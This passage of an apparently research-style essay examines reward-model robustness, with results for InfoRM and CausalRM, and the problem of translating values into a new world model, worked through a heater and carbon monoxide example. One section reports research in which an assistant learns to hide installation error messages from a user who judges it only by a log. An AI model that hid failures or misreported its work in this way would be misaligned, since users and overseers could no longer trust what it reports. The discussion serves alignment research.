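Compression removes some spurious features. Suppose raters care only about thoroughness, and longer responses tend to be more thorough. If the network can recognise thoroughness, length adds nothing to its predictions, and any positive $\beta$ favours dropping it. But length remains if the network can't recognise thoroughness, because length is then the best predictor available. It also remains if raters are swayed by length itself. And if the longer response is the more thorough one in every training pair, the objective has the same value whichever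 of the two features the network keeps.

Miao and colleagues found that policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than those trained against an ordinary reward model. This is consistent with InfoRM ignoring length, but a reward model that penalised length would also lead to shorter responses.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. They planted a spurious feature in Anthropic's data by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. Where only one response in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data they added the phrase to 30% of both kinds, so it no longer predicted which response was preferred. On data like the training set, the ordinary reward model was 11.4 percentage points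 less accurate than the same model trained on clean data, and InfoRM was 4.0 points less accurate than its clean-trained version.

InfoRM therefore relied on the phrase, but much less than the ordinary model did. The example above implies a smaller difference, since the phrase is an excellent predictor and takes little information to store. Perhaps the random noise in InfoRM's compressed values makes it harder for a network to depend heavily on any one cue. The example also assumes an exact bottleneck, while InfoRM uses an approximation and trains on limited data.

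Information that the bottleneck drops is also harder to recover. An ordinary reward model may represent the correct dose without using it, so a developer who later finds better-informed raters could retrain the final layer on their choices. A compressed representation may no longer contain the dose, although the layers before the bottleneck still might.

### A failure on mathematics

Yang and colleagues also tested InfoRM on mathematics, where the true quality of a response is easy to check. They trained reward models on preferences between solutions, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model against each one. They prompted the model to put its final answer in a box. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for two familiar sets of problems and the second is for five unfamiliar ones. GoalRM is another method that changes what the hidden layers represent by training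 them to tell preferred and rejected responses apart.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs of solutions | Policy's correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 66.9%, 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.9%, 83.0% | 67.8%, 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3%, 82.2% | 72.5%, 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1%, 82.5% | 48.0%, 49.9% |
| Yang and colleagues' model | 70.1%, 85.6% | 74.0%, 89.6% |

InfoRM was almost as accurate as the ordinary reward model at ranking solutions, but the policy trained against it got far worse. As training continued, the policy often produced truncated or incomplete solutions with no boxed answer. One problem asked for the smallest value of $A(B-C)$ using the numbers 4, 5 and 6. The policy wrote a program to find it but never gave the answer, $-10$. Yang and colleagues say the missing answers plausibly explain the fall in accuracy, but they don't establish how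 much of it came from missing answers rather than worse mathematics.

Their later test suggests why the policy could omit the answer without losing much reward. They replaced only the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one. The ordinary reward model gave the altered solution a lower score 65.0% of the time, but InfoRM did so only 29.1% of the time. When they replaced a wrong answer with the right one, InfoRM's score rose in 27.6% of cases. On average InfoRM's rewards still moved in the right direction, but in most cases they stayed the same or moved the wrong way.

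The final answer is the feature that most directly determines whether a solution is correct, and an ideal bottleneck would keep it. But the network can use it only by working out whether the answer is right. If it does this unreliably, the answer predicts the preference label weakly, and the compression penalty might remove much of the signal. Yang and colleagues used the penalty weight that Miao and colleagues had recommended, 0.1, which may have been too strong for mathematics. They report no InfoRM runs with a weaker penalty, so the failure may not apply to every version of the method.

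### Separating causal from non-causal features

Yang and colleagues propose CausalRM, a model that divides the hidden representation into two parts. One is meant to contain causal features, which determine how good a response is, and the other non-causal features such as length. The reward depends only on the causal part, which has 128 dimensions, compared with 512 for the non-causal part.

The causal part is trained to predict the preference label, with a compression penalty like InfoRM's. A small network is trained to reconstruct the original hidden representation from the two parts together, so that the model can't discard information. A second scoring layer is trained to predict the label from the non-causal part alone, but its gradient is reversed before it reaches the rest of the network. As the layer gets better at finding predictive information in the non-causal part, the network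 learns to remove it. Another compression penalty keeps the non-causal part from growing without limit.

On mathematics, the resulting policy gave more correct answers than the ordinary reward model's policy, and the reward fell in 86.1% of cases when the researchers replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Rewards also varied much less with solution length. Across groups of solutions of different lengths, the average reward had a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 for two methods explicitly designed to ignore length. With the planted phrase, CausalRM lost only 1.7 points.

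In conversation, a Qwen language model rated responses from CausalRM's policy better than those from InfoRM's in 45.5% of comparisons on familiar prompts and worse in 16.9%. But GoalRM, which has no separate causal part, came within about 1.5 points of CausalRM on both sets of mathematics problems, so much of the gain over an ordinary reward model doesn't require separating out a causal part.

The name "causal" is also stronger than the training signal can support. The second scoring layer removes information that predicts the label from the non-causal part, and the reconstruction goal discourages the network from discarding that information. A spurious feature that predicts raters' choices should therefore tend to move into the causal part, since the comparisons don't record why raters made those choices.

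Yang and colleagues prove that a model can recover the causal features, up to a reversible relabelling, but only under strong assumptions. The data must come from several environments in which the non-causal features vary enough while the link between causal features and reward stays fixed. For example, good answers might tend to be long in one environment and short in another. The learned causal part must also have the same distribution in every environment and be sufficient to predict the reward. Their training procedure doesn't use separate environments or enforce the same distribution across them, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their model finds the causal features. They acknowledge that recovering causal mechanisms from preference data alone remains an open problem.

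The theory therefore doesn't yet explain the model's good experimental results on length and the planted phrase. The length test also used mathematics, where a checked answer determines the label, so it doesn't show what happens when raters themselves favour longer responses.

Yang and colleagues tried to isolate the benefit of separation by removing it and keeping the compression penalty. Accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics pairs fell from 85.6% to 82.5%. But the results for this variant are identical to those for InfoRM, which suggests they come from the same run. InfoRM used a penalty weight of 0.1, while CausalRM used 0.001 for each part, so CausalRM's gain may come partly from lighter compression. Some compression seems to help, since removing both penalties from CausalRM cut its accuracy to 74.6%.

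## Judging a value translation that predicts human judgments

Reward models take text as input both before and after training. Their world model never changes, so no experiment on them directly tests a value translation. Applying their results to translation is an inference, and a small example shows where it is sound.

At the end of his paper, de Blanc describes another form of the problem, in which the agent has a single world model but its designers have assigned utilities to only some of the states. The agent must extend the utility function to the rest. Translating values by predicting human judgments raises the same problem, because people have judged only the states they know about and the new world model contains more.

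### A warm room in a larger world model

Suppose an agent looks after a room, and its old world model has two states. In state $a$ the room is warm and the heater is on. In state $b$ the room is cold and the heater is off. Raters have judged $a$ as 1 and $b$ as 0. The agent then adopts a better model that adds two states. In state $c$ the sun has warmed the room and the heater is off. State $d$ is like $a$, except that the air contains carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that nobody can see or smell.

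| State | Warm | Heater on | Gas | Raters' judgment | Utility if warmth matters | Utility if the heater matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | none yet | 1 | 0 |
| $d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | none yet | 1 | 1 |

Both utility functions fit the judgments, and they disagree on $c$. So do infinitely many others. If utility is a weighted sum of the three features,

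$$U = w_1 \cdot \text{warm} + w_2 \cdot \text{heater on} + w_3 \cdot \text{gas},$$

the judgments of $a$ and $b$ require only that $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The utility of $c$ is $w_1$, which could still be any number. One more judgment settles it. If raters judge $c$ as 1, then $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, so the heater matters only as a way of warming the room.

The utility of $d$ is $1 + w_3$. Raters see a warm room with the heater on, so they give $d$ a 1, as they did for $a$. They would do this even if $w_3$ were −100, so collecting more judgments of $d$ would only produce more 1s.

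*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives a general way to work out what a set of judgments leaves open. It describes each outcome by its real features and by the features the rater believes it has. The rater's verdict is a weighted sum of the believed features, and the outcome's true value is the same weighted sum of the real ones. The judgments cannot rule out any change to the weights that leaves those verdicts the same, and Lang and Forré call the resulting uncertainty about true values the ambiguity. If the rater judges only $a$ and $b$, the three weights can change by any amounts of the form $(x, -x, y)$. Judging $c$ as well narrows this to $(0, 0, y)$. Judging $d$ narrows it no further, because the rater believes that $d$ has the features of $a$.

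In their example, an evaluator judges four computer programs and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. The evaluator's verdicts are then compatible with a utility function that rewards security flaws.

### When a judgment can settle $d$

Lang and Forré also show that the learner can recover from the evaluator's mistake without anyone correcting it. If the evaluator judges a fifth program and notices the flaw there, the ambiguity disappears, and the learner can infer that the overlooked flaw was bad too. The equivalent for the heater is a state $e$, identical to $d$ except that the raters read a gas meter before judging it. If they judge $e$ as 0, then $w_3 = -1$, and the utility of $d$ is 0 even though every rater who judged it said 1.

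This works only if the learner's model of the raters has them noticing the gas in $e$ and missing it in $d$. Suppose the model instead has them always noticing, and the data are 99 judgments of $d$ and one of $e$. All 100 then count as judgments of the same features, and a least-squares fit predicts their average, 0.99. The fitted weight is $w_3 = -0.01$, as if the gas hardly mattered. An ordinary reward model has the same assumption built in, because the Bradley-Terry objective doesn't represent what a rater noticed.

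Prior knowledge can also replace a judgment. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a learner works out a child's taste in stories from three judgments instead of four, because it already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons and vice versa. A designer who is sure that nobody values heaters for their own sake can set $w_2 = 0$ and get the right answer for $c$ without asking anyone. But a designer who has never heard of carbon monoxide might set $w_3 = 0$ just as confidently and be wrong.

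### Matching the states to the reward-model evidence

The judgments test the difference between $a$ and $b$ directly. Reward models can handle differences like this well, as the open models did with safe and harmful answers.

No judgment separates warmth from the heater, so the judgments don't settle the value of state $c$. Reward models trained on the same judgments often disagree about such distinctions, as did Eisenstein and colleagues' separately pretrained models and the models that Christian, Thompson and colleagues built on Llama and Gemma. This suggests that two agents could learn from the same judgments of $a$ and $b$ and still disagree about whether to turn the heater off on a sunny day. Anyone who compared the agents could at least see that they disagreed.

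The repair is harder in real networks than in the example, where one judgment settles $c$ because there are only three weights, the raters never make mistakes and the designer already has a list of features. Reducing the gap between the Llama and Gemma models took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The right comparisons also have to come from people, since Bharadwaj and colleagues' models moved further from people's judgments of lists when trained on pairs that nobody had judged.

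There is less evidence on $d$ because it is an unjudged distinction, and most overoptimization experiments exclude such distinctions by taking their labels from a learned gold reward. The closest real case may be Eisenstein and colleagues' training for factual consistency, which made summaries shorter and less specific. The comparison isn't exact, since raters can see whether a summary is informative but weren't asked about that.

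It is mildly reassuring that when Wang, Du and colleagues' proxies were nearly indifferent to sycophancy, training left it about where it had started. Similarly, a translation that gives $a$ and $d$ the same utility doesn't push the agent towards $d$. The danger comes from anything that makes $d$ slightly more attractive, such as the heat and fuel saved in a real house by blocking the flue, which also fills the room with carbon monoxide.

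### Where the comparison with reward models breaks down

Reward models differ from value translations in at least four ways. Nobody has measured how much any of these differences matters, so each assessment here is an inference.

A reward model reads new responses in the same tokens as the responses it was trained on. An agent with a new world model has to score states that its old description can't express, so someone has to present those states to raters in a form they can judge. A mistake in this presentation counts as a mistake in the translation, even if the raters judge what they are shown perfectly. Christian, Thompson and colleagues met a mild version of this problem when they compared Llama with Gemma, whose vocabularies differ, and could use only the tokens that both contain. Translation should do worse than reward modelling here, probably much worse if the new world model differs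 from the old one as much as quantum physics differs from classical physics.

*Quick ratings.* Gleave and Irving allowed five minutes for a comparison, and many ratings come from non-experts. A value translation could use fewer, slower judgments. If a designer can find the states where the candidate utility functions disagree, a panel could spend a week on each one, consult experts and argue. Translation should therefore make fewer mistakes caused by haste. More time alone wouldn't help raters notice carbon monoxide, though one of them might think to use a meter.

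A reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model, which fills gaps in the reward training data with defaults learned from human writing. These defaults are often sensible guesses about what people want. An agent whose world model comes from cameras and motors lacks them. Its defaults for $c$ and $d$ would depend on which features its model happens to make simple, and these may not include people's concerns, so translation should do worse in this case. If the agent's world model is itself built on a language model, the two cases are about equal, and both would probably show traits inherited from the base model.

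*The optimiser.* Developers usually limit how far training can move a policy from its starting point. Suppose blocking the flue earns 0.1 in utility for the fuel it saves, and the starting policy does it 1% of the time. Under a KL penalty of weight 0.05, the odds of blocking it rise by a factor of $e^{2}$, which brings the share to about 7%. An agent that simply plans for the highest utility blocks the flue every time. Such an agent can also reach states that no rater has thought about, whereas a chat assistant can only write text. Translation should do worse here too, unless the translated utility function has a smaller role, such as vetoing plans from a separate, more conservative system.

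Three of the four differences mostly count against translation, and the fourth favors it only if someone chooses to spend the extra time. Reward models are therefore better evidence that a translation could have problems than that it would be safe. If a judgment target loses a distinction in ordinary text, where raters and network share a vocabulary and pretraining helps, there is little reason to expect it to keep a similar distinction when the world model changes.

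### Too little data or the wrong target

Reward models may fail because of limited data and imperfect training, in which case predicting human judgments would work as a target if developers collected enough good judgments and used them well. Or the target itself may be the problem, in which case even perfect predictions of human judgments would leave out things that people value.

The first reading has considerable support. More training data narrowed the gap between proxy and gold rewards in Wang, Du and colleagues' experiments, and larger proxies tolerated more optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The errors on $c$ are also the sort that another judgment corrects. A defender of the target can add that every learning method must generalise from limited data, so these failures are no special objection to learning from judgments.

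*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the best argument for the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited noisy comparisons are enough to find the best policy, but their proof assumes that raters see everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues show that when raters see only part of what happens, two outcomes that look the same to them can differ in value, and no comparison will reveal the difference.

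They illustrate this with an assistant that installs software while a user judges it from a log. The assistant can hide the error messages from a failed installation. If the log contains nothing about the program, the user can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it. A user who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer that log to one full of errors, and standard training then teaches the assistant to hide them. In a companion example, the user doubts that an installation took place when the log shows little output. This user prefers a long, detailed log, so the assistant produces one, although the user would rather not have to read it.

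Lang and colleagues compare a policy that looks best to raters but isn't with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. They prove that in a broad class of cases, where a given state always looks the same to the rater, the first policy must either make raters overestimate it more than they overestimate the second, or give up real value so that they underestimate it less, or both.

This problem comes partly from the standard training method rather than the target, because the method wrongly assumes that raters saw everything. Lang and colleagues gave a learner the correct model of what a simulated user believed and tested it in four settings of the two examples. It found the best policy in three, while the standard method found it in none. In the fourth, the judgments were compatible with several utility functions, and the learner settled on one that still favoured hiding errors. Their theory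 predicted the same ambiguity in one of the three successful settings, and they attributed that success to luck. They also constructed a case in which some utility functions that fit the judgments lead to worse behaviour than optimising for appearances.

A better interpretation of the judgments therefore recovers some of the loss, but it requires knowledge from outside them. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a learner can't infer both how people choose and what they value without further assumptions. Lang and Forré agree that nobody could specify people's beliefs precisely. They prove that a richer model can stand in for the true one if a linear map takes its features to the human's features and also reproduces the human's beliefs. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained network, since sparse autoencoders already map a network's activations linearly to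 features that people can interpret. The suggestion is preliminary, and they ran no experiment on it.

The two readings differ partly over what "human judgments" means. If the target is the judgments that real raters gave, the mistake about $d$ is part of the target. If it is the judgments that people would give with every relevant instrument and unlimited time, $d$ is a missing data point. The second definition keeps the mistake out of the target, but it leaves the designer with the hard problem of knowing which instruments are relevant before collecting the judgments.

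Each reading explains part of the evidence, but existing experiments can't measure how much. Where a gold reward supplies the labels, both readings predict that more data will help, so the improvement that Wang, Du and colleagues found doesn't favour either. The second reading probably matters more for translation than for chat assistants. People adopt a better world model because it makes finer distinctions, many of which raters won't be able to perceive. Most of what raters miss will be harmless, like radio waves, but a few things may be dangerous, like carbon monoxide. This argument rests on what new world models tend to add, and no one has counted these distinctions.

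### Predicting observations as well as judgments

One improvement is to require the summary to predict sensor readings as well as human verdicts. De Blanc's method already uses observations, but no human judgments. If the agent's sensors include a gas meter, a summary that predicts their readings has to distinguish $a$ from $d$.

It would still assign no value to the difference. The weight $w_3$ remains undetermined, and a network fitted to the raters' verdicts would probably leave it near its initial value. But the representation keeps the distinction, which makes it available for later judgments. Miao and colleagues' information bottleneck would tend to discard that distinction.

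The drawback is that the summary is full of detail that nobody cares about, including the exact flicker of the heater's light. It also depends on the sensors, so the right meter has to be in the room, and someone must still tell the raters what the meter shows. Lang and colleagues suggest letting people question the trained system about the aspects of its situation that matter to them. They point out that this requires translating from the system's world model into a human one, which is close to the original problem. Translating in this direction may be easier, since a person can ask about a particular room rather than translate a whole utility function.

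### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (2025) starts from a different question, which concepts are guaranteed to carry over between world models whatever anyone values. Its two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice wants a latent $\Lambda$ that she can be sure is a function of Bob's, without knowing which latent he uses. The paper's answer is that $\Lambda$ must satisfy two conditions:

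$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

Mediation requires that once Alice knows $\Lambda$, learning about $X_1$ tells her nothing more about $X_2$. Redundancy requires that she could work out $\Lambda$ from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone. The paper's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Alice could work out the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and the detailed states of two distant portions are independent given the temperature.

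The guarantee requires that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, meaning that it explains everything connecting $X_1$ and $X_2$. Anything that can be read from both $X_1$ and $X_2$ is part of that connection, so Bob's latent determines it. The conditions are also necessary. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent given $X_1$. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$ and, by the same argument, of $X_2$, which is the redundancy condition.

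Applied to the heater, this gives a result that the judgment target can't. Take two well-separated portions of the room's air, described down to their molecules. Either one reveals the temperature, and if the air has mixed, either one also reveals the concentration of carbon monoxide. Any new world model that agrees with the old one about the air, and explains what the two portions have in common, must therefore determine both. The difference between $a$ and $d$ survives although no rater can perceive it. Whether the heater is on doesn't carry over in this way, because the sun could have warmed the same air. It might carry over from other observations, such as a light on the switch and the reading of an electricity meter. (The paper doesn't discuss heaters, so this is an application of its theorem.)

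The guarantee covers what the concept refers to, not its value. An agent that is certain to retain the concepts of temperature and gas concentration still doesn't know that people like one and would be killed by the other. Human judgments would have to supply the weights, and they would have the same gaps as before.

A deeper objection is that people often care about things that observations from ordinary sensors don't determine, even approximately. Someone may care whether a friend's apology was sincere, or whether a painting is the original and not a perfect copy. If neither of two observations determines the answer, redundancy fails and the theorem guarantees nothing. Translation may still be possible, since the theorem only rules out a guarantee that holds for every latent Bob might use. But much of what people value most may be of this kind.

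The conditions also assume agreement that may not survive a change of world model. The paper proves that Alice's latent still has low entropy given Bob's when there are small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about $X_1$ and $X_2$. An agent usually changes its model because the new one predicts better, so the guarantee applies only to observations on which the old model was already right. These still include many observations, such as the temperature of rooms. A natural latent also doesn't always exist. An exact one exists only if the two observations are independent given some quantity that each determines, and the paper notes that the interesting cases in practice are usually approximate.

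### Keeping several candidate translations

An agent could keep several translations that fit the judgments and, where the translations disagree, act cautiously or ask people. For example, "warmth matters" gives $c$ a value of 1, while "the heater matters" gives it 0. An agent that used the lower value would leave the heater running on a sunny day, which wastes a little fuel but does no serious harm. An agent that asked would need only one judgment to choose between the two translations.

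The method depends entirely on which candidates it includes. Both of these give $d$ a utility of 1, so the agent detects no problem, just as an ensemble shows no sign of an error that all its members share. The designer could instead keep every utility function compatible with the judgments, a set that Lang and colleagues describe exactly. If the judgments allow some change to the utility function, they also allow any multiple of that change. The worst-case utility of $d$ then has no lower bound, and a cautious agent would never enter $d$. But it would also never enter a state that differs from $a$ only in the radio waves passing through the room. Under the new world model almost every state differs from the judged ones in some imperceptible way, so the agent could hardly do anything.

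Limiting how much an unjudged feature can matter would help, but something has to determine those limits. If each unjudged feature can change utility by at most 1, the worst case for both the gas and the radio waves is a utility of 0, the same as a cold room, so the agent treats a harmless difference as seriously as a lethal one. Lang and colleagues list cautious learning under this kind of ambiguity as future work. Wang, Liu and Blanchet found with reward models that too much caution also has drawbacks.

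Keeping several candidates therefore works well for states like $c$. For $d$, it can work only if some candidate already treats the gas as important, and that concern has to come from something other than the raters' verdicts, such as a toxicology textbook in a pretraining corpus.

### Checks for anyone proposing a judgment target

These checks follow from the reward-model results and the heater example. No one has tried them together on a real change of world model.

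1. Specify whose judgments the summary should predict, how long those people have and what instruments they can use. A proposal that says only "human judgments" hasn't yet decided what happens to $d$.
2. Search for features that fit the existing judgments equally well, find the new states on which they disagree, and have people judge those states. The designer's own opinion about what people would say doesn't count as a judgment.
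3. Plant differences that the designers know about and the raters probably can't detect, such as a gas in some of the rooms. If the verdicts don't change, collect more judgments anyway and see whether the translated utilities separate. If they stay equal, the missing information has to come from better-equipped raters or from outside the judgments.
4. Record what each rater could see, and who gave each judgment. A learner needs the first to use a verdict given with a gas meter properly, and the second to tell indifference from a split between people who want the room at 18 degrees and people who want it at 24.
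5. Translate from at least two separately built world models using the same judgments, and compare the results on the new states. Disagreement shows where the judgments decide little. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both translations may rest on the same mistake.
6. Keep the full representation, even if the utility function uses only a compressed summary of it. People who later learn about carbon monoxide will then have something to attach their judgment to.
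7. Let an optimiser work against the translated utility function in a simulation, and measure the results with a test that doesn't depend on the original raters. For the room, that could be a meter which played no part in training. Proposers should write down in advance which states they expect the optimiser to favour, since almost any outcome can be explained afterwards.
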